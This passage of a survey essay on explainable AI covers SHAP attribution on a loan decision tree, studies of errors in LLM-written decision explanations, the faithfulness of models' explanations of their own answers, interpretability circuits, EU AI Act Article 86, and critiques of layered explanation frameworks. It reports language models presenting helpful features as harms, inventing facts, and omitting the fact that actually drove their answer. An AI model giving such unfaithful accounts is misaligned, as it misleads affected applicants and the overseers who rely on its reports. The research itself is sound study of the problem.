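Here $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ change before $i$.

The decision tree in Bello and colleagues' second case approves an applicant who has a credit score of at least 600 and either an income above $40,000 or at least two years of employment. The applicant has a score of 580, an income of $28,000 and six years of employment. A worked example can compare this applicant with a reference applicant who has a score of 700, an income of $50,000 and one year of employment, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0.

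| Order in which the values change | Effect of credit score | Effect of income | Effect of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score, income, employment | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit score, employment, income | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, credit score, employment | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Income, employment, credit score | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Employment, credit score, income | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Employment, income, credit score | −1 | 0 | 0 |
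| **Average (SHAP score)** | **−0.83** | **−0.33** | **+0.17** |

A higher income would not improve this applicant's chances, because the tree rejects everyone with a credit score below 600, whatever they earn. If the score rose to 600, the tree would approve the applicant at the present income, because six years of employment is enough. The −0.33 for income comes entirely from comparisons with someone who has a good credit score and only one year of employment. It would therefore be false to tell this applicant, "Your low income also counted against you, so a higher income would improve your chances," although that is a natural way to put the −0.33 into words.

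GPT-4's advice in that case study also misses this. It correctly tells the applicant to raise the credit score, but says only that the bank would fully evaluate the application, whereas the tree shows that the bank would approve it.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists similar mistakes from published research, where papers have stated that a feature caused a prediction, that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its score, or that one feature matters more than another for the real-world phenomenon. No standard attribution method supports such statements without strong additional assumptions. To make causal claims about the world, a researcher needs a separate causal model, such as one of how income affects repayment.

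Language models may make the problem worse because their users want a story. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, distinguish a plain description of SHAP scores from a narrative, which relates the main features to each other in context. These narratives typically link the features to the decision by cause and effect. SHAP doesn't provide those links, so the language model has to take them from its general knowledge. Musicco, Danese and colleagues (2026), who are building a system that adapts narratives to different audiences, warn in *Who Are You Explaining To?* about this confusion of attribution with cause.

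### How often the sentences are wrong

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured errors in explanations written by language models. They trained models on four datasets about credit, employment and education, and selected 100 unfavourable decisions from each. Five language models then wrote an explanation of each decision, using the person's details and the three most important SHAP scores. The table shows how often the explanations gave the correct feature values, directions of influence and order of importance.

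| Language model | Value | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The most common error was to present a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision, which Van den Bulck and colleagues call a plausible falsehood. It accounted for 86% of the errors about direction. The two small models made this error with more than half of all helpful features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it with 3%.

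Some explanations contained invented facts. For a third of the students, all three main features pointed towards passing, so the language models had no obvious reason to give for the unfavourable decision. In these cases, two of the models presented strengths as weaknesses, for example by describing students who had never failed a class as having "faced challenges in the past". In the employment data, GPT-4o mini described people who had received outside job offers as having received few.

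These errors affected some groups more than others. Having one to five years of experience always helped employees in the data, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. Because more women than men had this much experience, only 37% of women received an explanation that correctly stated whether the most important feature helped or hurt them, compared with 70% of men.

A true statement can also do harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote explanations of at most 250 words for law school applicants. For 38% of non-white applicants, but only 12% of white ones, the explanation included an assurance that race or other protected characteristics had played no part in the decision. Explanations with this assurance covered fewer of the applicant's other characteristics.

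Van den Bulck and colleagues expect faithfulness to improve as language models do, and the gap between the cheap and expensive models supports this. But they compared the explanations with the SHAP scores, which may themselves be misleading. They also didn't study how applicants react to the explanations.

A checking program can remove many of the errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), one language model wrote an explanation and another extracted its claims. Simple code compared the claims with the SHAP table, and the first model revised the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful explanations by 90%.

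The check covers the same three properties as the table above and assumes that the SHAP scores describe the model correctly. "Your income of $28,000 counted against you, so earning more would help" could pass on all three even if earning more would not help. To catch that error, the program would have to run the bank's model with a higher income.

Well-written explanations may also fail to help. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), language models stood in for human readers and judged forecasts of a household's electricity use. In one task, they estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with SHAP scores and accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also received a written explanation, which is not a significant difference. Across five tasks, the study found that explanations raised the judges' confidence but not their accuracy.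 A control with placebo text suggests that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised their confidence. When the inputs were unusual, explanations seemed to make the judges worse at recognising unreliable forecasts. Language models may not react as people do, but the results resemble those of several experiments on human reliance.

### When language models explain themselves

A language model can explain its own answers as well as another model's decisions, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text often refers to goals and beliefs, as in "the user wants a short answer, so I should leave out the details", so it looks like a first-order explanation in the sense of Dazeley and colleagues. But the model generates the explanation as text, just as it generates the answer, and the explanation may not include what determined the answer.

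Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing one fact in a question. If the answers change a lot, that fact matters to the model, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares each fact's effect on the answers with the effect the explanations imply. On one medical exam question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on a Claude model's answers (0.32, compared with 0.10 for the next largest). Claude's explanations never mentioned it, but often mentioned facts that mattered much less. The same fact was among the most influential for GPT-4o, whose explanations rarely mentioned it. This is a single question, chosen for discussion, so it shows that such omissions happen but not how common they are.

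*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a broader and more encouraging measurement. It counts an explanation as useful if it helps other models predict how the model that wrote it will behave, and finds that explanations generally do help. An explanation is highly misleading if every predicting model that uses it gets the answer wrong. About 7% of explanations from frontier models were highly misleading, compared with about 15% from two small open-weight models. Rates also varied with the subject. In a dataset on breast cancer recurrence, misleading explanations were most strongly associated with changes to whether the patient had received radiation therapy.

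The two results are compatible, because explanations can be a good guide in most cases and still omit the decisive fact in some. But Rudin's complaint about 90% fidelity also applies to the 7%, since users usually can't tell which explanations are misleading.

These tests concern the facts in the question that influenced the answer. Those facts are the zero-order information on which the higher levels depend. If a model's explanation omits the fact that changed its answer, there is also less reason to trust the goals and beliefs it mentions.

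### Features and circuits inside a model

Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity rather than what it writes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers also look for circuits, which are parts of the model that together produce a particular behaviour. In circuit tracing, they try to follow these causal mechanisms from input to output.

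*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classifies circuits as representations of causal mechanisms and feature attributions such as SHAP as simple approximations of a model. It considers natural-language explanations particularly prone to confabulation, because many plausible stories can fit the same behaviour. A proposed circuit is easier to test, because if it is right, changing part of it should change the output in a predictable way.

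Finding an interpretable feature is not enough to show that it matters. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied how GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, judges whether film reviews are positive. They used SHAP to score features from a 32,768-feature sparse autoencoder, then switched features off or strengthened them to measure their real effects. SHAP scores for individual examples predicted the direction of the effects better than averaged scores did. Their apparent advantage in identifying the most important features came from how active the features were. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that researchers should test direction and importance separately, and that agreement between attribution methods can't replace direct intervention.

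The layered frameworks can classify both kinds of explanation, but they have trouble using them:

- **The five levels of Dazeley and colleagues.** A circuit that connects an input to an answer gives a zero-order explanation. If researchers found a circuit that represents a goal, it could support a first-order one. A model's written reasoning gets its level from its content, so text about goals counts as first-order even if those goals had no influence.
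- **The three levels of Bello and colleagues.** Circuits belong at level 1, with other tools for developers. A language model could translate them for the public, with the risks that translation brings. A model's account of itself is harder to place, because it arrives in plain language at level 3 without any level 1 explanation beneath it. Bello and colleagues acknowledge that explaining the language models themselves remains a challenge.
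- **The persuasive framework of De Silva and colleagues.** Circuits could serve in the foundation layer and written reasoning in the layers above. But doctors can only judge whether an explanation makes medical sense, so their feedback would favour plausible reasoning over an accurate circuit that looks strange.

Zednik's questions suit circuits better. A circuit helps developers answer the "how" question, but it is of little use to the refused loan applicant. It would help her more to know which change to her application would reverse the decision, provided someone had run the model to check.

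### The right to an explanation in EU law

For that applicant, the social level may also involve a legal right. Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, that person is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer, here the bank, must provide them, rather than the model's developer.

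The right covers most of the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those used in credit scoring, education and employment, but not those used in critical infrastructure. Other laws can make exceptions to it, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 86 is narrower than the social level of Bello and colleagues. It gives one person an explanation of one decision, while citizen juries and public audits would examine how a system treats people in general. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that the article doesn't address differences between the explanations that social groups receive. Each applicant sees only their own letter, so none could notice that women's letters contain more errors than men's.

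Article 86 doesn't prescribe a method either. For the decision tree, a good answer could be short, such as "The bank's system automatically refused the application because the credit score was below 600." A list of SHAP scores would probably not be clear to most applicants, and a circuit diagram certainly wouldn't be.

It is hard to establish when people can start using this right. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gives 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act as a whole still became applicable on 2 August, but the main rules for Annex III systems moved to 2 December 2027. The amending law (EUR-Lex) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86, which grants this right, is in Chapter IX, so it still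 applies from 2 August 2026.

However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until December 2027, a bank could argue that Article 86 doesn't cover its scoring model because the model doesn't yet legally count as high-risk. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and that legislators chose not to postpone the article.

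Article 111(2), also amended, exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market or in service before the Chapter III rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make such systems comply. On a literal reading, a private bank that starts using a scoring model before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes its design may owe refused applicants no explanation under Article 86, though they may still have a right to one under other EU law.

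## Objections to sorting explanations into layers, 2021 to 2026

Article 86 may entitle a refused applicant to an explanation, but it doesn't specify which kind the bank should give. A layered framework could help the bank choose if the levels were well defined and described something in the bank's system, but critics doubt that either condition is met. Some also think the bank should prove that its system works instead of explaining it. The Tempe investigation suggests that a full explanation has to include causes outside the system.

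### The same explanations in four frameworks

If explanations fell into natural levels, researchers working separately should find roughly the same ones. The table shows where four frameworks place four kinds of explanation. An asterisk marks a placement that follows from a framework's definitions but that its developers don't state.

| Explanation | Doran and colleagues | Dazeley and colleagues | Hoffman and colleagues (1 to 7) | Bello and colleagues (1 to 3) |
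|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted rules | Material for a "truly explainable" system | Zero-order | 4* | 1 |
| Saliency map | Comprehensible | Zero-order | 1* | 1 |
| "Why not" answer | Comprehensible* | Zero-order or first-order | 4 or 5* | 1 or 3 |
| Goal-based explanation | Comprehensible* | First-order | 4* | 2* |

Some of these differences arise only because some frameworks include more detail than others. Hoffman and colleagues put rules three levels above a saliency map, while Dazeley and colleagues put both at the bottom. It is harder to reconcile where the frameworks place extracted rules. Doran and colleagues hope that such rules will help systems produce complete arguments of their own, the most advanced kind of explanation they describe. Bello and colleagues list rules among the basic tools for developers.

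Some "why not" answers rank above goal-based explanations in Bello and colleagues' framework but below them in Dazeley and colleagues' framework. Bello and colleagues give the example of someone asking an email filter why it didn't label a message as a promotion, which is a level 3 conversation. They cite Broad-XAI, which includes explanations of an agent's goals, as an approach to level 2. For Dazeley and colleagues, a filter has no goals of its own, so its answer is zero-order and ranks below any goal-based explanation. They would count a "why not" answer as first-order only if the question concerned motives, such as why a chess program didn't wish to move its rook to a particular square.

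Defenders of the frameworks can reply that each one orders a different thing. Dazeley and colleagues order explanations by content and Bello and colleagues order them by audience, so the two frameworks can place the same explanation differently without contradicting each other. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) supports this reply, finding that some taxonomies in the field classify methods, others classify the explanations that systems provide, and a smaller group classifies what users want explained.

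The reply works, but it means that evidence for one framework can't support another. Avetisyan and colleagues found the most trust at level 2 of situation awareness, but that doesn't support second-order explanations, which belong to a different framework despite the shared number. A bank also can't determine an explanation's level from the method alone. Bello and colleagues place counterfactual examples at level 1, but a chatbot could give the same information in a level 3 conversation.

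### Different kinds of explanation without a ladder

A deeper objection is that explanations may differ in kind, so that no single ladder could hold them all. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four types by what people want to do with them. The loan examples are illustrations:

| Type | Purpose | Example for a loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Expose the model's inner mechanisms | This part of the network combines income and debt |
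| Explication | Make an output understandable | The bank refused you mainly because of your credit score |
| Expectation | Find stable generalisations about the model | It refuses everyone with a score below 600 |
| Role | Justify using the model in its social setting | A loan officer reviews every refusal |

Yao arranges these types along two axes, one from mechanistic to social and the other from particular to general. The scheme rests on a theory of causation from the philosophy of science, in which X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or the probability of its values. An explanation identifies something a person could change. If someone asks why a model labelled a photograph as a wolf, one answer is the snow in the picture and another is the mix of labels in the training data. The first is useful for changing this output and the second for retraining the model. Yao would judge each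 answer by how well the corresponding intervention works.

On this view, a more detailed explanation can't simply replace a more general one. A programmer who wants to know why a program crashed gains little from an account of the electrons in the processor, even though their movement runs the program.

A little notation shows what a ladder would require. Let $u_i(a)$ be how useful explanation $a$ is for purpose $i$. Explanation $a$ is at least as good as $b$ for everyone only if

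$$u_i(a)\ge u_i(b)\quad\text{for every purpose } i$$

Suppose a circuit diagram scores 9 for debugging the loan model and 1 for helping an applicant, while a sentence about the 600-point threshold scores 2 for debugging and 9 for helping the applicant. Neither explanation is better for both purposes. Weighting and combining the scores would rank the two explanations, but a developer and an applicant would choose different weights and get different rankings.

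Dazeley and colleagues have a good answer to part of this objection. Their levels build on one another because an agent's goals explain its action only together with what it perceived. Yao also accepts that one type of explanation may depend on another, and adds a social level to Marr's three levels of analysis. The objection therefore still allows levels to be ordered by dependence, as long as a level isn't treated as better than the ones it depends on.

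The objection is stronger against the claim that people need all the levels before they accept a decision. An applicant who wants to reapply needs to know about the 600-point threshold. It's hard to see what she would gain from learning how the system models cultural expectations, if it models them at all. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of science, where different types of explanation suit different goals. The levels a person needs therefore depend on the case, and often she won't need all of them.

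### Whether a model has reasons

A loan officer who says she refused an application because of the applicant's low income is giving a reason. She thinks low income makes default more likely and that the bank should avoid defaults. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that XAI methods can't give reasons of this kind for black-box models. Both Zerilli and Baum and colleagues had defended the view that they can.

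Graff considers the two main families of views about what a reason explanation is. On the first, a reason is a state of the agent that causes its action or disposes it to act. The state must also involve a normative attitude, roughly that the agent takes something to count in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how the internal states of a black-box model could meet this requirement. On the second view, a reason explanation shows the decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought the action right, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. A SHAP score of −0.25 for income provides no such answers. Graff suggests treating XAI outputs as other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones, and warns that talk of reasons may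 create false expectations and lead to over-reliance.

Dazeley and colleagues largely agree with Graff about models that only make predictions. They don't ask for first-order explanations from these models, and such explanations seem the most open to Graff's objection because they refer to beliefs and desires.

They do want first-order explanations from agents that store goals, such as Winikoff's coffee-fetching agent, which has a readable entry recording that it prefers its own staff card to a colleague's. If changing that entry led the agent to take the colleague's card, the explanation would be true as a causal statement, even if a philosopher denied that the entry is a preference in the human sense. First-order explanations can therefore be given without claiming that machines have reasons.

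However, they lose some of their power to justify trust. For example, the robot that goes the long way round a room says, "I wanted to avoid breaking the vase." From a person, this would suggest a general concern for other people's belongings, so the owner might leave the robot alone with a glass table. But the robot's objective covers only that vase. "My route score includes a penalty for breaking this vase" sounds less natural but would give the owner a better idea of what to expect.

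Giving a reason also tends to commit a person to it. A loan officer who tells one applicant that income was decisive will feel some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way, but printing a reason doesn't change the model that made the decision. Dazeley and colleagues' case for trust draws on how people explain themselves to each other, and this commitment doesn't automatically carry over to machines.

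The hardest cases are learned systems, including some language models, that seem to pursue goals but have no readable list of those goals. A first-order explanation of such a system is only a hypothesis until researchers test it by changing the system's internal states.

### Explanation as part of a social system

Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, doubt that anyone can judge an explanation apart from the setting where people use it. They draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that society consists of communication, which combines information, utterance and understanding. In XAI, the information is what an explanation program selects about a model. The utterance is the form that information takes, such as a chart or a spoken sentence. Understanding is what the recipient makes of it, which depends on the social system the recipient is acting in, such as law, medicine or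 science.

Suppose a report states that the Tempe software kept discarding its tracking records. An engineer would read that as a fault to repair, a lawyer as possible evidence of negligence, and an insurer as a matter of who pays. The statement's content is the same for all three, so its level in Dazeley and colleagues' scheme doesn't change. But each of them needs different further information before accepting or rejecting it.

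Keenan and Sokol illustrate the point with medicine. Doctors usually accept results from a blood-analysis machine without asking how it works, because a manufacturer, a certification body and the technician who inspects it have taken over much of the uncertainty. In another example, doctors wanted to understand the causes behind predictions from Sepsis Watch, a model that warns of a dangerous reaction to infection. Nobody could interpret the model, so its developers focused on showing that it worked within the hospital's existing relationships.

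Keenan and Sokol object to designers thinking the job is finished once they supply an explanation at the right level, but they don't reject layered explanation. They call Broad-XAI "complementary" to their approach and offer Luhmann's theory as a structure for its Nth-order level, which concerns cultural expectations. They also agree that people need to be able to ask follow-up questions.

The two approaches use "second-order" in different senses, which can easily cause confusion. In Luhmann's theory, second-order observation means observing how another observer observes. Any explanation of a model would qualify, including a saliency map that Dazeley and colleagues call zero-order.

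Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, takes the same theory further. People explain themselves without revealing their thoughts or the activity of their neurons, so she sees a double standard in demanding that machines disclose their internal processes. In her account, an explanation is a reformulation that lets a conversation continue. It succeeds if the other person understands enough to respond, object or elaborate, even if it differs from what the algorithm did.

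That standard is too weak by itself. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her income, when its decision tree rejected her only for her credit score. She can respond, object and elaborate, perhaps by sending her payslips. The conversation goes well, but she spends her effort contesting something that didn't affect the decision. Esposito wants explanations to give people control over what machines do, but false explanations can't reliably do that.

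Keenan and Sokol are more cautious and warn that post-hoc methods often can't guarantee correct explanations. They advise designers, in fairly general terms, to start from existing procedures, find where a model would be useful, prepare for the questions people will ask, and preserve the distribution of risk and responsibility in the organisation. They describe the theory as "highly abstract" and don't test the advice. They argue convincingly that the level of an explanation doesn't determine its effect, but a hospital would still need its own trials to find out what does.

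### The charge that XAI confuses its levels

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should be replaced rather than better organised. They criticise post-hoc explanations meant to give users justified trust in complex models, but not models that people can read directly. They also accept that XAI tools help developers find faults.

One objection from Afroogh and colleagues is that XAI invites people to confuse levels of explanation. An explanation of a person or a machine can be at one of three levels: the biological or algorithmic, the psychological, and the behavioural. People sometimes mix these up when they explain themselves. For example, someone may say that he chose a seat for the lighting when he actually chose it because he is left-handed. XAI methods usually calculate something algorithmic, such as the influence of a feature, but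 people describe the result in psychological terms such as belief and reasoning. Users may then imagine human-like thought behind a statistical operation.

Dazeley and colleagues' rule against attributing motives to image classifiers offers some protection, but only to people who know it. A language model that turns SHAP scores into a friendly letter can easily reintroduce psychological language.

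Afroogh and colleagues also rely on levels, and object only to explanations given at the wrong level. They recommend algorithmic insights for developers, behavioural explanations for domain experts and actionable outcomes for end users, which resembles the audience-based scheme of Bello and colleagues.

They also argue that explaining a black box with a second, simpler model is self-defeating. If the second model matches the first completely, people could use it instead and would have no black box to explain. If it doesn't, someone needs a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on without end.

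Neither half of this dilemma seems fatal. Finding a readable model that could replace the black box would be a success, and it's what Rudin recommends. The endless series begins only if an imperfect explanation is useless without another. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) gives a good reason to reject that assumption. Scientists learn from idealised models that misrepresent their subject, such as a physics model that ignores friction. Similarly, LIME's weighted sum for the three-input neuron was wrong about one row of the table, but it correctly showed that the first input mattered most.

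This defence works best for people who know what the model leaves out. Unlike a physics student who knows that a problem ignores friction, a refused applicant does not know which row LIME got wrong. *Put it to the Test* (2025) takes a sensible middle position for science, arguing that XAI outputs can contribute to genuine understanding as part of proper research and that researchers should make them testable.

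### Testing instead of explaining

Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing explanations for users with a "behavioral box". Qualified experts would certify a system after verifying that its outputs are reliable, and users would rely on the certificate. Afroogh and colleagues compare this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have taken safely for decades although scientists don't fully understand how it works. Research into the inner workings of models would continue, but users wouldn't have to wait for its results.

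Afroogh and colleagues argue that explanations are a poor safeguard, citing a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias. This is a serious result for anyone who relies on explanations to expose a faulty model, but it doesn't show that certification would have caught the bias. Afroogh and colleagues also cite Hoffman and colleagues' scorecard as showing that interactive adaptation contributes most to users' understanding, although no users took part in the scorecard exercise.

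Testing has a weakness of its own, because it covers only the situations that arise in the tests. If a dangerous situation occurs with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance that $n$ trials never include it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A situation that arises once in 1,000 trials has about a 37% chance of never appearing in a test of 1,000 trials. An engineer who knew that the Tempe software discarded tracking records could have built a test for that problem. Ordinary testing would also have missed the asthma problem in the pneumonia model. In both cases, experts can use an explanation to decide where to test. Buijsman (2026) likewise argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that accuracy is not enough, and defends requirements for explainability.

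Some decisions also can't be tested. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, separates outputs that people can verify from those they can't. A biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous, and winning a game of Go can show that a strange move was good. But no test can show that an algorithm picked the best candidate for a job. Even if the person hired does well, someone the company rejected might have done better.

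Only some loan decisions can be verified. A bank eventually learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but it normally can't learn whether the people it refused would have. Verification therefore works worst for refused applicants, who are the most likely to want an explanation.

Robbins nevertheless doesn't think that post-hoc explanations can fill the gap. He compares them to translations from a language nobody knows. Machine learning is useful because it finds patterns that people can't put into words, so people can't check an explanation against the pattern it describes. He accepts that explanations can help people learn. If a method highlights an unexpected feature of cancerous moles, researchers can investigate it even if the explanation doesn't match the model perfectly. But he thinks post-hoc explanations are unlikely to have any ethical value. In a hiring decision, people ought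 to evaluate the considerations themselves, and an unreliable report of those considerations adds a second opaque process.

The comparison with translation is helpful but makes checking an explanation sound harder than it is. Someone who knows no German could test a note's German translation by giving it to German speakers and watching what they do. Researchers can similarly change one feature of an application and see whether the model responds as the explanation implies. This can expose a false explanation, though it won't reveal everything about the model. If repeated tests showed that a hiring model marked candidates down for gaps due to parental leave, that finding would surely have ethical value, though people would still have to decide what to do about it.

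Robbins limits his argument to post-hoc explanations of single outputs and leaves aside models that people can read directly, such as decision trees. These models seem the better choice where nobody can verify the decisions, because a hiring committee, for example, can debate the considerations a model uses before applying it to any candidate. Where outputs can be verified, Afroogh and colleagues are probably right that a user needs good evidence of performance more than an account of the algorithm. The experts who produce that evidence still need explanations to know what to test.

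### Causes outside the machine

The NTSB attributed the Tempe crash mainly to the operator's inattention, but also to Uber's failings as a company. None of the five kinds of explanation that Dazeley and colleagues describe would include these causes, because all five concern how the car's software reached its decision or produced its explanation.

A better explanation program wouldn't solve this. Let $s$ stand for everything the car has recorded, including its software, settings and sensor data, and let $h$ be the program that turns this into an explanation $e$:

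$$e=h(s)$$

Two companies' cars could have identical records of a crash even though one company supervised its operators carefully and the other didn't. Since the record $s$ is the same, the explanation $e$ must be the same too, whatever its level, so it can't show which company was negligent.

Engineers could make the car record more. A camera facing the operator would let the car report that she was looking down. As XPLAIN did for medical advice, the car could also store its designers' reasons, such as Uber's reason for delaying the brakes. But if the company never assessed a risk, there is no assessment to store, and the company decides what its cars record. Outside investigators can ask about things that nobody recorded.

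The newer frameworks partly allow for such causes. Yao's role explanations place a model in its social context, on the grounds that administrators, not models, have the power to decide what happens with an output. The social level of Bello and colleagues includes citizen juries and participatory audits. Keenan and Sokol add that an organisation's responsibility doesn't reduce to the mental states of its members, so even a full account of what the operator and each engineer were thinking could miss a procedural failure. In all these cases, though, people have to do the explaining, so a framework can have a level for organisational causes only if it doesn't require every explanation to come from the system.

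The same difficulty may grow as companies link several AI agents together. Afroogh and colleagues point out that failures can then come from how agents, tools and controls interact, which no explanation of a single model would reveal. They recommend audit trails that nobody can secretly alter.

Under this objection, the five levels can still describe what an agent can say about its own decisions. But the objection undermines the hope of Dazeley and colleagues that a car's own explanation could replace an expert investigation after an accident. They allow that the cause might be a mechanical failure, a wrong setting or a manufacturing fault, but these are all faults in the car. They also expect deeper explanations to help people assign blame, and cite work by Awad and colleagues in which people blamed machines less than humans when an AI failed to take over from a human driver. An explanation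 limited to the car could also distort blame by drawing attention to the software and the pedestrian and away from the company that put the car on the road.
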